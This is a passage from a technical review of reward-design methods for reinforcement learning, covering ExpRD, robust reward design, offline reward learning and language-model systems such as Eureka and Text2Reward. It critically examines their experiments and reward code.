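Among the rewards that meet both conditions, ExpRD looks for the most informative. Let Q_h(s, a) be the discounted reward from the current step and the next h steps if the learner takes action a in s and then follows a selected policy π. The gap at horizon h is

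δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a).

At h = 0, this compares immediate rewards only. The target δ\*(s, a) is the gap over an unlimited horizon under the original reward. One measure of informativeness is

I(R) = −Σ max(0, δ\*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a)),

where the sum covers a chosen set of horizons, all states and all suboptimal actions. The best possible score is 0.

With its sparse reward, the vacuum cleaner in the bedroom gets no immediate reward whether it drives to the hall or into the wall, so δ₀ is 0. Hitting the wall once lowers its long-run reward by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. Horizon 0 therefore lowers the score by 0.09. Horizon 1 does not lower it, because by then a robot that drives straight home has reached the dock and one that hits the wall first has not.

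Potential-based shaping scores 0 if the potential is the optimal value function. Each suboptimal action then has an expected immediate reward of −δ\*(s, a), and optimal actions have an expected immediate reward of 0. The gap is the same at every horizon, so a learner that considers only the next reward acts optimally. ExpRD is designed to approximate this as closely as possible with only a few rewarded states.

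If the teacher has already chosen the states, the problem is tractable. The gaps are linear in the reward, so I(R) is concave and the constraints are linear. With the measure above, the problem can be written as a linear program. It always has a solution because the original reward meets every constraint.

Choosing the states is harder, because there are 1,712,304 ways to choose five from 48. ExpRD adds one state at a time, always the one that raises the score most, which takes 230 optimisations. The teacher can also give a bonus to states that seem important, such as doorways.

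Devidze proves that, under certain conditions, this greedy search achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible improvement in the score. The fraction depends on the score's curvature and gradients. The theorem requires a smooth score with an added penalty on large rewards, so it doesn't directly cover the measure above, which has kinks. The theorem also bounds the improvement in the score, not learning time, so the claim that ExpRD speeds up learning depends on experiments.

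### An experiment with four rooms

The main experiment uses a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms, with the goal in the top right corner. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability 0.1 a different action replaces the one it chose. The original reward is 10 for leaving through the goal, and γ is 0.95. Devidze trained Q-learning agents on each designed reward and scored them on the original reward, averaging over 40 runs.

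In five states, including the four doorways, the hand-crafted baseline gives a reward of 1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other. Another baseline uses this reward's value function as the shaping potential. The table shows how many episodes agents needed to reach 95% of the total expected reward.

| Reward | States with reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.1557 | 20,570 |
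| Hand-crafted | 6 | −0.1122 | Never |
| ExpRD, the same five states | 6 | −0.1070 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, B = 3 | 4 | −0.0842 | 1,514 |
| Shaping from the hand-crafted reward | 49 | −0.0797 | 146 |
| ExpRD, B = 5 | 6 | −0.0709 | 822 |
| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0.0000 | 90 |
| Shaping from the optimal value function | 49 | 0.0000 | 15 |

ExpRD cut the training time by a factor of 25 with five extra rewarded states. The hand-crafted reward shows why the invariance condition matters. It has nearly the same informativeness as the ExpRD reward on the same states, but it changes the task, and agents trained on it never reached 75%. The choice of states also matters, since training was about nine times as fast with three states that ExpRD selected as with the five preselected ones.

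Informativeness predicts learning speed only roughly. Shaping from the hand-crafted reward scored lower than ExpRD with B = 5, but the agent learned the task with it in under a fifth as many episodes. Two rewards had the perfect score of 0, yet learning took six times as long with one as with the other.

Learning was fastest by far with ordinary potential-based shaping using the optimal value function. A teacher who can run ExpRD has already computed that function, so the reason to use ExpRD is that people can read the reward it produces. The episode counts also exclude the teacher's work in solving the task. That work is worthwhile only if someone else, such as a student, still has to learn the task.

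For larger environments, Devidze groups similar states and designs a reward for the groups. In a task where the agent moves along a line, picks up a key and then goes to the goal, Q-learning failed with the original reward but succeeded with an ExpRD reward on five groups plus the goal. But the guarantee for grouped states is weak. With γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 10, a mismatch of 0.01 in the transition probabilities within groups allows a loss in value of up to 380, even though the agent can earn at most 10 in this task.

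### When the agent does not respond as expected

These methods assume that the agent will find an optimal policy, but when several policies are optimal, the designer may care which one the agent follows. Suppose a defender wants to lure a hacker away from a real server, worth 3 to the hacker, to a decoy. The defender can add at most 3 units of reward to the decoy. If the defender adds all 3, the hacker is indifferent between the decoy and the real server. A solver that breaks ties in the defender's favour reports success, but the hacker may still attack the real server.

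*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a game in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. The follower has its own MDP and reward r(s, a). The leader can add a reward x(s) ≥ 0 to certain states, up to a total budget of C. The follower then maximizes r(s, a) + x(s), while the leader wants it to visit the chosen states as much as possible.

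The problem is harder when the leader specifies only which outcomes are good, not which policy the follower should use. A linear program is enough to induce one specific policy, but finding the best policy the leader can induce is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers often handle such programs well but have no polynomial-time guarantee.

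Their solution is to avoid ties between follower responses. Each response is optimal for some region of reward allocations, which may be empty, and at the edge of that region another response may become equally good. An interior-point allocation lies strictly inside the region, so small changes to the added rewards leave the response optimal. If another response were tied with it there, some small change would favour the other one. A tie can remain only if each state that can carry extra reward is visited equally often under both responses, in which case the leader gets the same payoff from either.

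If the defender has a budget of 4, allocating 3.5 to the decoy avoids ties and still works if the defender has underestimated the real server's value by less than 0.5.

Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal interior-point allocation exists whenever the leader could achieve the best payoff without spending the whole budget, assuming ties are broken in its favour. They also prove that without such an allocation, no solution is robust to tie-breaking. The defender therefore has no robust solution when the budget is exactly 3.

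The paper also gives guarantees for followers that aren't fully rational, under three models of how they err. In one common model, the probability of choosing an option falls exponentially as its payoff falls. If the hacker weights each option by e raised to its payoff, he still attacks the real server 38% of the time when the allocation is 3.5 units, and 27% of the time when it is the full 4. A more robust solution reduces the loss from such errors but doesn't prevent them. In the paper's tests, which included network defence, the new solution was more robust than the standard one in every case and took a reasonable amount of computation.

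A reinforcement-learning agent also makes mistakes while it trains, but these mistakes may not follow any of the three models, so the guarantees don't automatically apply.

### Recorded data in place of a model

If the designer has to estimate the transition probabilities, the solver may return a reward that works only in the estimated model. Komanduru and Honorio prove that the reward from their program also makes π optimal in the true environment if the estimation error in the gap constraints is at most β/2, where β is the smallest gap that the best reward achieves when its absolute values sum to 1.

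The number of samples that guarantees this grows roughly with the square of the number of states and with 1/β². Because the constants are large, the bound for ten states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and β = 1 is about 69 billion samples for 95% confidence, even if the agent can reach every state from the start in one step with probability 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

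In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from N recorded expert trajectories, each H steps long, and don't require the model or the policy. They count how often each combination of state, action and next state occurs. They use linear-programming duality to test whether a reward makes the expert optimal. Finding the best policy for a given reward is a linear program, and its dual gives upper bounds on the value of any policy. If one of these bounds equals the expert's value, the expert is optimal.

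Because the data contain sampling error, Kim and colleagues loosen the constraints and accept a difference of up to ε_g between the bound and the expert's value. All the conditions remain linear, so the designer can use another linear program to choose from the set of acceptable rewards.

The guarantee is weaker than with a known model. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the expert's value is within ε of the value of any policy that visits no state-action pair more than B times as often as the expert does. Values here lie between −1 and 1, and

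ε = ε_g + (1 + B)γᴴ + (1 − γᴴ)√((2/N) log(1/δ)) + B(1 − γᴴ)√((2|S||A|/N) log(2/δ)).

Adding trajectories shrinks the last two terms but not the second, which comes from cutting each recording off after H steps. The paper's experiments use γ = 0.95 and H = 20. If B is 5, the second term alone is 2.15, which is more than the largest possible difference between two values, so the bound guarantees nothing however many trajectories there are.

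A large enough B extends the guarantee only to policies that stay within the state-action pairs the expert uses, although Kim and colleagues state that it extends to all policies. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, the data contain no information about the other actions. A reward of −1 for everything the expert does and 0 for everything else can then pass the test if ε_g isn't too small, even though every deviation from the expert gets a higher reward.

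The zero reward always passes too. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues also record trajectories from a poor policy, such as a random one, and choose the acceptable reward under which the expert outscores that policy by the widest margin. This also steers the choice away from the −1 reward, under which the random policy does better than the expert.

The method was tested on random environments with ten states and two actions, where the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. Over 200 runs for each sample size, the optimal behaviour under the linear program's rewards was generally closer to the true optimum than under rewards from a maximum-likelihood method. Adding human judgements about which of two trajectories was better reduced the error further. Each judgement adds one linear constraint, as a trajectory ordering does, with some slack because people's answers can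 conflict.

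## Eureka: evolutionary search over reward code

The methods covered so far need either the transition probabilities or recordings of an expert. Eureka needs neither, because it tests each reward by training an agent on it in a simulator. Ma and colleagues released the system in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

### The search loop

The user supplies a task description, the environment's source code and a fitness function F. One of the descriptions is just "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible". Ma and colleagues then run this search:

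1. A script extracts the code that defines the observations, such as joint angles and speeds. It leaves out any existing reward code.
2. The language model receives this code, the task description and some general advice on writing rewards. It writes 16 candidates independently. Each must return the total reward and the value of every component.
3. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains one policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
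4. F scores the policies.
5. For the best candidate, a program writes a summary of how training went, the reward reflection.
6. The language model receives the best candidate with its reflection and writes 16 new versions.
7. After five iterations, Eureka keeps the highest-scoring reward function from any of them.

Eureka runs this whole search five times from scratch and returns the best result.

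Eureka samples 16 candidates in each batch, partly because some crash. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash would be 1 in 65,536. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the first batch contained at least one working program for every environment.

The reward reflection lists the value of each component and of the fitness at about ten points during training. The prompt adds rules of thumb. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, the agent can't optimise it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. The model should also rescale any component much larger than the others.

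In one run on the humanoid, the component for speed grew from about 1 to 204 during training, while the component for posture stayed at about 3.3. The speed component was e^v, where v is the forward velocity. The language model changed it to e^(v/5), so a speed that had produced 204 now produced about 2.9. It also rescaled the posture component and added a penalty for energy use, and the score, F, rose from 3.79 to 4.37. F alone would have given the model only the 3.79, without showing that the speed component far outweighed the posture component.

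To save space, Eureka keeps only the latest reward and its reflection in the prompt. In the pseudocode, each iteration starts from the best candidate of the previous one, even if an earlier candidate scored higher. The best score can therefore fall from one iteration to the next, but the search returns the best reward found in any iteration.

Eureka ran five searches per task, each with five iterations of 16 samples, which makes 400 candidate rewards and up to 400 training runs. Across the paper's 29 tasks, that is 11,600 candidates. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so a task took at most five days, or 40 processor-days. This is practical only because the simulator trains thousands of copies of a robot in parallel, and 400 training runs on a physical robot would not be feasible.

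### An example of edited code

Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

| Part of the reward | First version | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | e^(−20 × error) | e^(−30 × error) |
| Fingertips | Distance from the object to the nearest fingertip | e^(−10 × distance) |
| Spinning | None | Penalty for speeds above 0.5 |
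| Total | Rotation + fingertips | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × fingertips − 0.2 × penalty |

The first edit makes the rotation component stricter. When the object is about 52 degrees off target, the component falls from 0.37 to 0.22.

Ma and colleagues describe the second edit as a change of functional form, but it also corrects an error. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand was rewarded for keeping its fingertips away. The new version gives the most reward when a fingertip is at the object.

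The third edit introduces an error by making the speed penalty shrink as the object spins faster, when it should grow. The penalty is e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) for speeds above 0.5. After weighting, it subtracts 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6, 0.016 at 1.0 and 0.0001 at 2.0.

The same mistake appears in another run on this task, where the model wrote that it was adding "a penalty for large angular velocities". The score, which counts consecutive successes, rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each score comes from a single training run, so the rise could be chance.

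The rotation component has a flaw that no edit fixed. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. But the code treats the reversed version as the largest possible error, so the rotation reward can be almost zero even when the object is oriented correctly.

Eureka can succeed with faulty reward code because it selects rewards by the behaviour they produce. A faulty component can remain in the selected reward if it does no harm in training. This makes the search robust to such faults, but a high score is not evidence that the code does what its comments describe.

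### Language to Rewards

The closest earlier system gives the language model much less freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, use two language-model steps. The first step turns an instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template, for example with the height of the robot's torso. The second turns the description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions. The resulting reward has the form

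R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each rᵢ measures a deviation from a target ψᵢ, such as the difference between the current and desired torso height. The function nᵢ turns the deviation into a penalty that is lowest when the deviation is zero. People write the functions in advance, and the language model chooses which to use and sets the targets ψᵢ and weights wᵢ.

The system uses a planner instead of training a policy. The planner computes a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again, so the user can watch the robot move and correct it in conversation. With GPT-4, the system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a hand. A comparison system, in which the language model could only combine ready-made skills, handled 50%.

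The template makes the output predictable, but it limits the reward to what the template's designers foresaw. In Ma and colleagues' version for the humanoid, the language model set a target speed of 3.6, although the task was to run as fast as possible, so the reward penalised the robot for running faster than that. This reward scored no better than the sparse reward.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues evaluated Eureka on 29 tasks covering ten kinds of robot, using a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 came from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark, or Dexterity, in which two robot hands perform tasks such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other.

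Eureka had three baselines. The first was the human rewards, written by the researchers who built the benchmarks. The second was the sparse reward, which was F itself. The third was an adaptation of Language to Rewards, with reward functions taken from the human rewards where possible.

For Isaac Gym, Ma and colleagues report a human-normalised score,

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

so the sparse reward scores 0 and the human reward 1. For Dexterity they report success rates. They trained five policies on each final reward, took the best of ten checkpoints from each run and averaged the five results.

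According to the abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure appears to include ties. The results section reports that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. Appendix F plots the success rate for each Dexterity task but doesn't count the ties. Some ties are likely because two of the Isaac tasks measure fitness by how long the robot keeps a pole or ball balanced, and good policies may all reach the time limit.

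The other headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%, or a score of 1.52. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging so that a few very high scores would not dominate the average. If Eureka did worse than the sparse reward on a task, the lower limit also hides by how much.

The 52% is an improvement in the normalised score, not in the success rate. If the sparse reward succeeds 10% of the time, the human reward 12% and Eureka 16%, Eureka's normalised score is 3 and the human reward's is 1. A gain of four percentage points over the human reward would then count as an improvement of 200%.

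Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but far worse on complex ones. The comparison is uneven because the adapted version of Language to Rewards had access to parts of the human rewards but generated only 80 candidates per task and weighted all components equally. In the original system, the language model sets the weights. The smaller number of candidates doesn't explain the result, since Eureka was already ahead after its first iteration, when it had produced the same number.

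Two further tests suggest that Eureka doesn't depend on one model or simulator. With the weaker GPT-3.5, its scores fell but still matched or exceeded those of the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. On a humanoid in another simulator, MuJoCo, Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and researchers have since rerun Eureka with newer models.

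### Where the improvement comes from

Removing the reward reflection, so that the language model received only the fitness values, lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%. The score fell most for robots with many joints. For this test, Ma and colleagues averaged over the restarts instead of taking the best one, which better represents a typical search.

The Eureka paper also tests whether revision works better than sampling more first attempts. Two iterations of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts on both benchmarks. This supports revision at a small budget, but the full search uses five iterations, or 80 candidates, per restart, and the paper doesn't compare that with 80 first attempts.

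Starting from a human reward helped on every task Ma and colleagues tried. For pouring from a kettle, the human reward gave a success rate of 11%, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. The revised reward used the same variables as the original, but it multiplied the component for bringing the spout to the bucket by about five and cut the influence of the finger positions to less than a third of what it had been. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that even trained people often set the numbers in a reward wrongly.

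Ma and colleagues checked whether Eureka was just reproducing familiar rewards by measuring the correlation between its rewards and the human-written ones over all the steps of a training run. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, but the Eureka reward did better than the human one. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka can find principles that go against human intuition.

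One of their two published examples looks more like a lucky mistake. The reward is again for turning an object with a robot hand, and it has a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward. The code computes an overlap d between the current and target orientations. Because of the sign reversal, both d = 1 and d = −1 mean that the object is on target, while d = 0 means that it is half a turn away. The code pays these amounts for rotation:

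| Overlap d | Position of the object | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On target | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | A third of a turn away | 0.78 |
| 0 | Half a turn away | 1.00 |
| −1 | On target | 1.65 |

An object on target with d = 1 receives no more reward than one half a turn away. But the reward is highest at d = −1, which is also on target, and this may be why the reward function works. It scored 1.45 times as high as the human-written one.

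The other example, a reward for opening a cabinet, had a normalised score of 11.98 and is simpler to explain. It includes the term e^(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. At x = 0.39, the threshold for success, this term is about 2,400, while the other two terms are at most 1 each. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on the quantity that F measures, but it rises with any progress.

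Eureka's best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Training it required a two-stage curriculum, which people designed. Ma and colleagues first used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. Neither the first policy alone nor a policy trained on the spin from the start completed one full cycle.

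### How fair the comparison with people is

Ma and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned to make the human rewards work well. This favours the human rewards, so Eureka's lead might be larger with neutral settings. But Eureka also selected its rewards under the same settings, and the best reward can change with the learning algorithm. The results therefore don't show how well the rewards would work with another algorithm.

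Taking the best of ten checkpoints measures a training run's peak performance rather than its final performance. All methods were scored this way, but it benefits erratic training most, and Ma and colleagues note that learning curves with Eureka's rewards were less smooth on average. Someone who wants to use the policy can also pick the best checkpoint if F is available to identify it.

The comparison is most uneven in the number of attempts. Eureka chose the best of 400 candidates by their scores on F, while each human reward was a single finished function. The people who wrote these functions had probably revised them too, since one contains many disabled lines from earlier attempts, but nobody knows how often. The experiment shows that a large automatic search can beat the rewards that came with these benchmarks, but not that GPT-4 designs better rewards than an expert with the same 400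 training runs.

Each candidate gets only one training run, so its score is noisy and the search can also select a candidate that was merely lucky. Ma and colleagues train five new policies on the selected candidate so that this luck doesn't inflate their final figures. The search may still have discarded better candidates, and trial runs that are too short can misrank them.

### Later attempts to make the search cheaper

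Eureka was still a standard baseline in 2026. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search as a tree, and *MLREF* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier rewards, both compare their methods with it. Both allow Eureka 80 candidates per task, a fifth of the original number.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines where the search wastes effort. When Eureka was run with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, performance got worse during the search in 23% of the Isaac tasks. In three quarters of these cases, the language model had changed only the numbers in the reward, not its components. On one task, the normalised scores in iterations two to five were 1.045, 0.898, 1.019 and 0.955. Some searches kept returning to the same few values, which may be partly because Eureka's prompt doesn't show the model which values it has already tried.

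Their remedy is to have the language model choose the reward components and to set the numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next values to test. Their system also skips near-duplicate rewards. On average, it needed 39.5 training runs per Isaac task, compared with 68.7 for Eureka, and 57.8 per Dexterity task, compared with Eureka's 80.1.

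*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) introduced a similar system, CoUR, in April 2026. The language model writes several versions of each reward component, and CoUR compares their wording and meaning. If the versions differ a lot, CoUR treats the component as uncertain and prompts the model for alternatives. It then tunes each component separately with Bayesian optimisation and recombines them.

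Both papers use the 29 tasks from the Eureka paper:

| Reward | Isaac score (human = 1) | Dexterity success |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| Eureka, according to Yang and colleagues | 1.61 | 46.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' system | 3.42 | 67.5% |
| Eureka, according to Mo | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| CoUR | 5.62 | 65.6% |

CoUR's lead over Eureka on Dexterity is about ten percentage points, but the two figures for Eureka differ by almost nine points, so results from different papers are hard to compare. With DeepSeek-V3, Eureka was less than one point ahead of the human rewards. The Isaac averages are even less reliable. An average of 5.62 is possible only without Ma and colleagues' limit of 3, and without that limit one task can change the average substantially. With nine tasks, a single score of 12 adds 1.33.

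The evidence on how much computation CoUR needs is weaker. Mo reports that checking for uncertainty reduced the number of training iterations by 20%. Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster than having the language model tune the numbers, and it needed 25% less computation for comparable results. These figures compare versions of CoUR with one another. Mo does not compare the number of training runs in CoUR and Eureka, so the reduction relative to Eureka is unknown.

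Tuning components separately is also questionable in principle, because the right size of one can depend on another. In the vacuum-cleaner example, a bonus for moving towards the dock is harmful on its own but harmless with a matching penalty for moving away. Separate tuning also requires a performance measure for every component instead of a single overall measure.

### Who decides what counts as good

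All these searches depend on F, the fitness function. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs one that people can easily define, and that some goals, such as running with a stable gait, are hard to put into a formula.

People can get F wrong even for simple tasks. The appendix lists two door tasks whose descriptions both ask the robot to close an open door, but F counts success when the distance between the door handles is above 0.5 in one task and below 0.5 in the other. At least one of these entries seems to be wrong, though it may be only a misprint. A search cannot detect such an error and would find a reward that produces the wrong behaviour.

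Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, mainly criticize Eureka for being unable to define good performance itself, although it automates the refinement of rewards. They also object to its need for source code, which may be unavailable or badly written.

LEARN-Opt instead starts from a written description of the robot and the task. A language model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it. It then writes one program that computes this measure from recorded behaviour and another that ranks the candidate reward functions. LEARN-Opt repeats this to produce three such pairs of programs, which choose the best candidate by majority vote. The rest of the search resembles Eureka's.

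Cardenoso and Caarls compared the two systems on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano for both. Each system ran ten times per task, with 40 candidates per run. The table shows how well agents performed on four new random seeds, by measures that the researchers wrote themselves:

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
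|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average run of either system was worse than the original reward on every task. For each system, the best of ten runs beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, though many of the differences are within the noise. A single run of Eureka with a small model will therefore probably do worse than the original reward. Eureka's success depends on Ma and colleagues' practice of restarting the search and keeping the best result.

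LEARN-Opt's good results come from the best of ten runs, which Cardenoso and Caarls identified with their own measures. This weakens the case for LEARN-Opt as a replacement for F, because a user without such measures would need another way to choose among the ten. When they gave LEARN-Opt their measures to use during the search, its average run improved on four of the five tasks. The system descriptions also took human work, since the researchers adapted them from documentation and source code.

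With a human-written F, a high score shows that the agent does what someone specified. A high score is weaker evidence of this in LEARN-Opt, because a language model interprets the task both when it writes the reward and when it writes the judges. Using three judges protects against random errors, but if the model makes the same mistake in interpreting the task each time, the judges will give the wrong behaviour a high score.

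Ma and colleagues had already proposed an alternative, in which a person watches the agent and describes what is wrong. They tried this on the humanoid, with one candidate reward per iteration and a written comment in place of the automatic reflection. The first reward produced a kind of squat jump, so the person asked for running. The second produced a "duck walk" with a low torso, and the third made the robot hop on one foot. The fifth reward, written after four comments, produced the final gait.

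Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower and so scored lower on the original F, which measures only speed. This shows that F left out something people care about, but the study covers only one task and one pair of videos.

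Part of the feedback also required someone to read the code. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that giving them would take no expertise, but the last comment pointed out that the language model had dropped a penalty that was in the previous version.

Another error stayed in the code until the end, and nobody commented on it. From the second version on, the reward included a term meant to penalize a robot for having both feet off the ground. However, the term checks two joint forces instead of foot contacts, and the code sums the result over all the simulated robots, so every robot got the same deduction whether it jumped or not. A person watching the video can see that a robot hops, but can't tell from it that the penalty for hopping doesn't discourage it.

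## Text2Reward: reward code revised from human comments

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses comments from a person watching the robot as the normal way to revise a reward, which was only a side experiment in Eureka. A language model writes one reward program, an agent trains on it, and a person watches videos of the result and says what should change. The system needs no fitness function and doesn't search through many candidates.

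### From an instruction to a reward program

In Text2Reward, experts describe the environment by hand as a set of Python classes, whereas Eureka extracts its description from the source code. For the tasks with a robot arm and cubes, the environment class has entries for cube A, cube B and the robot. The robot class has entries for the gripper's position and the joint speeds, and a function that checks whether the gripper is holding an object. Each entry has a type and often a comment. This format is more compact than a full list of variables, and language models have seen a lot of Python in training.

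The system then works as follows:

1. The prompt combines the classes with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." It names the usual parts of such a reward: the gripper's distance from the object, the object's distance from its goal, and a penalty on large actions. It also suggests nested if statements, so that the reward can change from one stage of the task to the next.
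2. The prompt describes helper functions, for example for distances between points and for rotations.
3. The system can add one solved example. It compares the instruction with those in a library of tasks and retrieves the most similar one, together with its reward code. It excludes the expert's solution to the task at hand.
4. The language model explains what the task means and then writes the reward function.
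5. The system runs the code. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.
6. A standard algorithm, PPO or SAC, trains a policy on the reward.
7. The user watches videos of the policy. The next prompt contains the old code, a description of what the robot did and the user's comment.

Xie and colleagues call the version without a solved example zero-shot and the version with one few-shot.

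Running the code before training cut the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero. In a separate check without any repair, 13 of 100 zero-shot programs and 10 of 100 few-shot programs had errors. The most common error was using an attribute from a different class.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists three requirements for this kind of system: the feedback must compile, execute and accurately reflect what the user meant. Step 5 covers only the first two. In the zero-shot program for pushing a chair, one term is meant, according to its comment, to give more reward the faster the chair moves towards the target. But the formula divides by the chair's speed, so the term depends only on the direction of movement and is undefined when the chair stands still.

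### A staged reward for lifting a cube

The appendix of the Text2Reward paper prints the few-shot program for Lift Cube. At each time step, it computes the reward like this:

1. If the cube is at the required height and no joint is moving faster than 0.2, the reward is 5 and the program ends.
2. Otherwise, the robot gets 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube. This is 1 when the gripper is at the cube and almost 0 at half a metre.
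3. If the gripper is holding the cube, the robot gets another 1.
4. Only in that case, it also gets 1 − tanh(5h), where h is how far the cube is from the target height.

The zero-shot program has similar ingredients but adds most of them up at every step, whatever the stage. These are the rewards from both, leaving out a small penalty on large actions in the zero-shot version:

| Situation | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
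|---|---|---|
| Gripper 0.2 m from the cube | 0.24 | −0.152 |
| Gripper at the cube, not holding it | 1.00 | −0.072 |
| Holding the cube on the table | 2.24 | 0.128 |
| Cube lifted 0.1 m | 2.54 | 0.168 |
| Cube lifted 0.18 m | 2.90 | 0.200 |
| Cube lifted 0.2 m, robot at rest | 5.00 | 0.194 |

The few-shot reward rises at every stage, with clear jumps for grasping and finishing. The zero-shot reward peaks when the cube is still 0.02 m below the height at which the task counts as done, because it compares the target height with the height of the cube's centre, which starts 0.02 m above the table. The difference in reward is tiny, and a trained arm may well lift the cube past the peak, but the reward doesn't encourage it to.

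The few-shot reward also relies on an unstated condition, that the run continues after success. If the run ended at success, a successful robot would receive 5 once, while a robot that held the cube just below the line would receive nearly 3 per step. Over an unlimited run with γ = 0.95, the second robot's discounted total would be almost 60.

Xie and colleagues tested whether stages matter by removing every if statement from the expert-written rewards and adding up the remaining terms. The resulting rewards did about as well as the zero-shot code on three easier tasks, including Lift Cube, but failed on three harder ones.

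However, much of the few-shot program is not new. Its structure, variable names and amounts match the expert reward for Pick Cube, a closely related task that was probably the retrieved example. The few-shot program for Pick Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same amounts as in the expert reward for Lift Cube. This program did better than the expert reward for Pick Cube, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that language models can also tune the numbers in a reward. GPT-4 seems more likely to have copied numbers that an expert had chosen for Lift Cube.

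### Results with GPT-4 in 2023

Xie and colleagues used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 17 manipulation tasks. Ten came from Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. The other seven came from ManiSkill2, whose tasks include stacking cubes, turning on a faucet and pushing a swivel chair. The researchers trained five policies per reward, with algorithm settings tuned for the expert rewards, as in the Eureka experiments.

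On 13 of the 17 tasks, the generated rewards were comparable to or better than the expert ones in both final success rate and learning speed. On four tasks, they beat the expert reward on one of these measures. These rewards were generated in a single pass, with no human comments on the code or the videos. The Meta-World programs were all zero-shot, so copying from a retrieved example can't explain those results.

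The two clear failures were Push Chair and Stack Cube. On Push Chair, the zero-shot code, which includes the faulty speed term, failed, but the few-shot code solved the task reliably. Neither kind of code solved Stack Cube reliably at the first attempt. A solved example didn't always help, since the zero-shot rewards worked better on Turn Faucet and Open Cabinet Door. The cabinet door result is odd because the zero-shot code gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the handle is still, even if the door is closed. A robot could earn that by doing nothing, but the trained robots opened the door.

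For walking robots, Xie and colleagues invented six tasks that had no expert reward. They trained policies on zero-shot rewards, watched 100 rollouts of each and agreed among themselves which ones counted as successes:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant (four legs) | Move forward | 94% |
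| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95% |

These figures are weaker evidence than the manipulation figures, because the judges had built the system and there was no other reward to compare with. The code also doesn't always explain the behaviour. For example, the back-flip code rewards forward movement and the speed of the foot joint in either direction, but has no term for the body turning over backwards.

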